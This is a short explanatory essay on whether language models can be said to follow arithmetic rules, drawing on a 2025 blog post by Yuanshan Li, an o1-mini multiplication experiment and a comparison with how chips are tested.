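People trust children and calculators to add without first answering the sceptic, as Yuanshan Li points out in the 2025 blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*. Schools give children exams to make sure that they have learned to add, and manufacturers test chips to make sure that they compute correctly. Li grants that such testing doesn't refute the sceptic, but says that it provides an "operational guarantee" that a child or a chip will behave as the rule requires, which seems to be all we want in practice.

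It is harder to say what a language model would have to do to justify such a guarantee. Li cites an experiment by Yuntian Deng in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 69.2% of problems that multiplied a six-digit number by an eight-digit number. That hardly looks like knowing how to multiply, although people also make mistakes with long numbers. The model could multiply four-digit numbers perfectly, which would be enough for a nine-year-old to pass an exam.

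Li concludes that exam scores alone are a poor sign of rule-following. Written steps may not help, Li argues, because they are just more output. Li compares a model that makes an error in its steps and resists correction to the tortoise in a Lewis Carroll story, who accepts every statement of a rule of inference but never draws the conclusion. In 2025, Li considered research on the inside of networks too limited to show whether large language models follow rules.

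A circuit that adds two 64-bit binary numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, so no manufacturer can test them all. Engineers can rely on far fewer tests because they know the design and are mainly checking that each chip matches it. A neural network comes with no such design, so the same number of right answers is weaker evidence about sums nobody has tried.

Using an operational standard also means assuming which rule is right. A teacher marks an exam by comparing the answers with the real sums, and a manufacturer compares a chip's output with what the chip is supposed to compute. Tests like these can show whether a network adds reliably enough for a particular use, given the lengths and kinds of sum involved. An answer of 7 counts as a mistake in these tests because the people who set them want addition.
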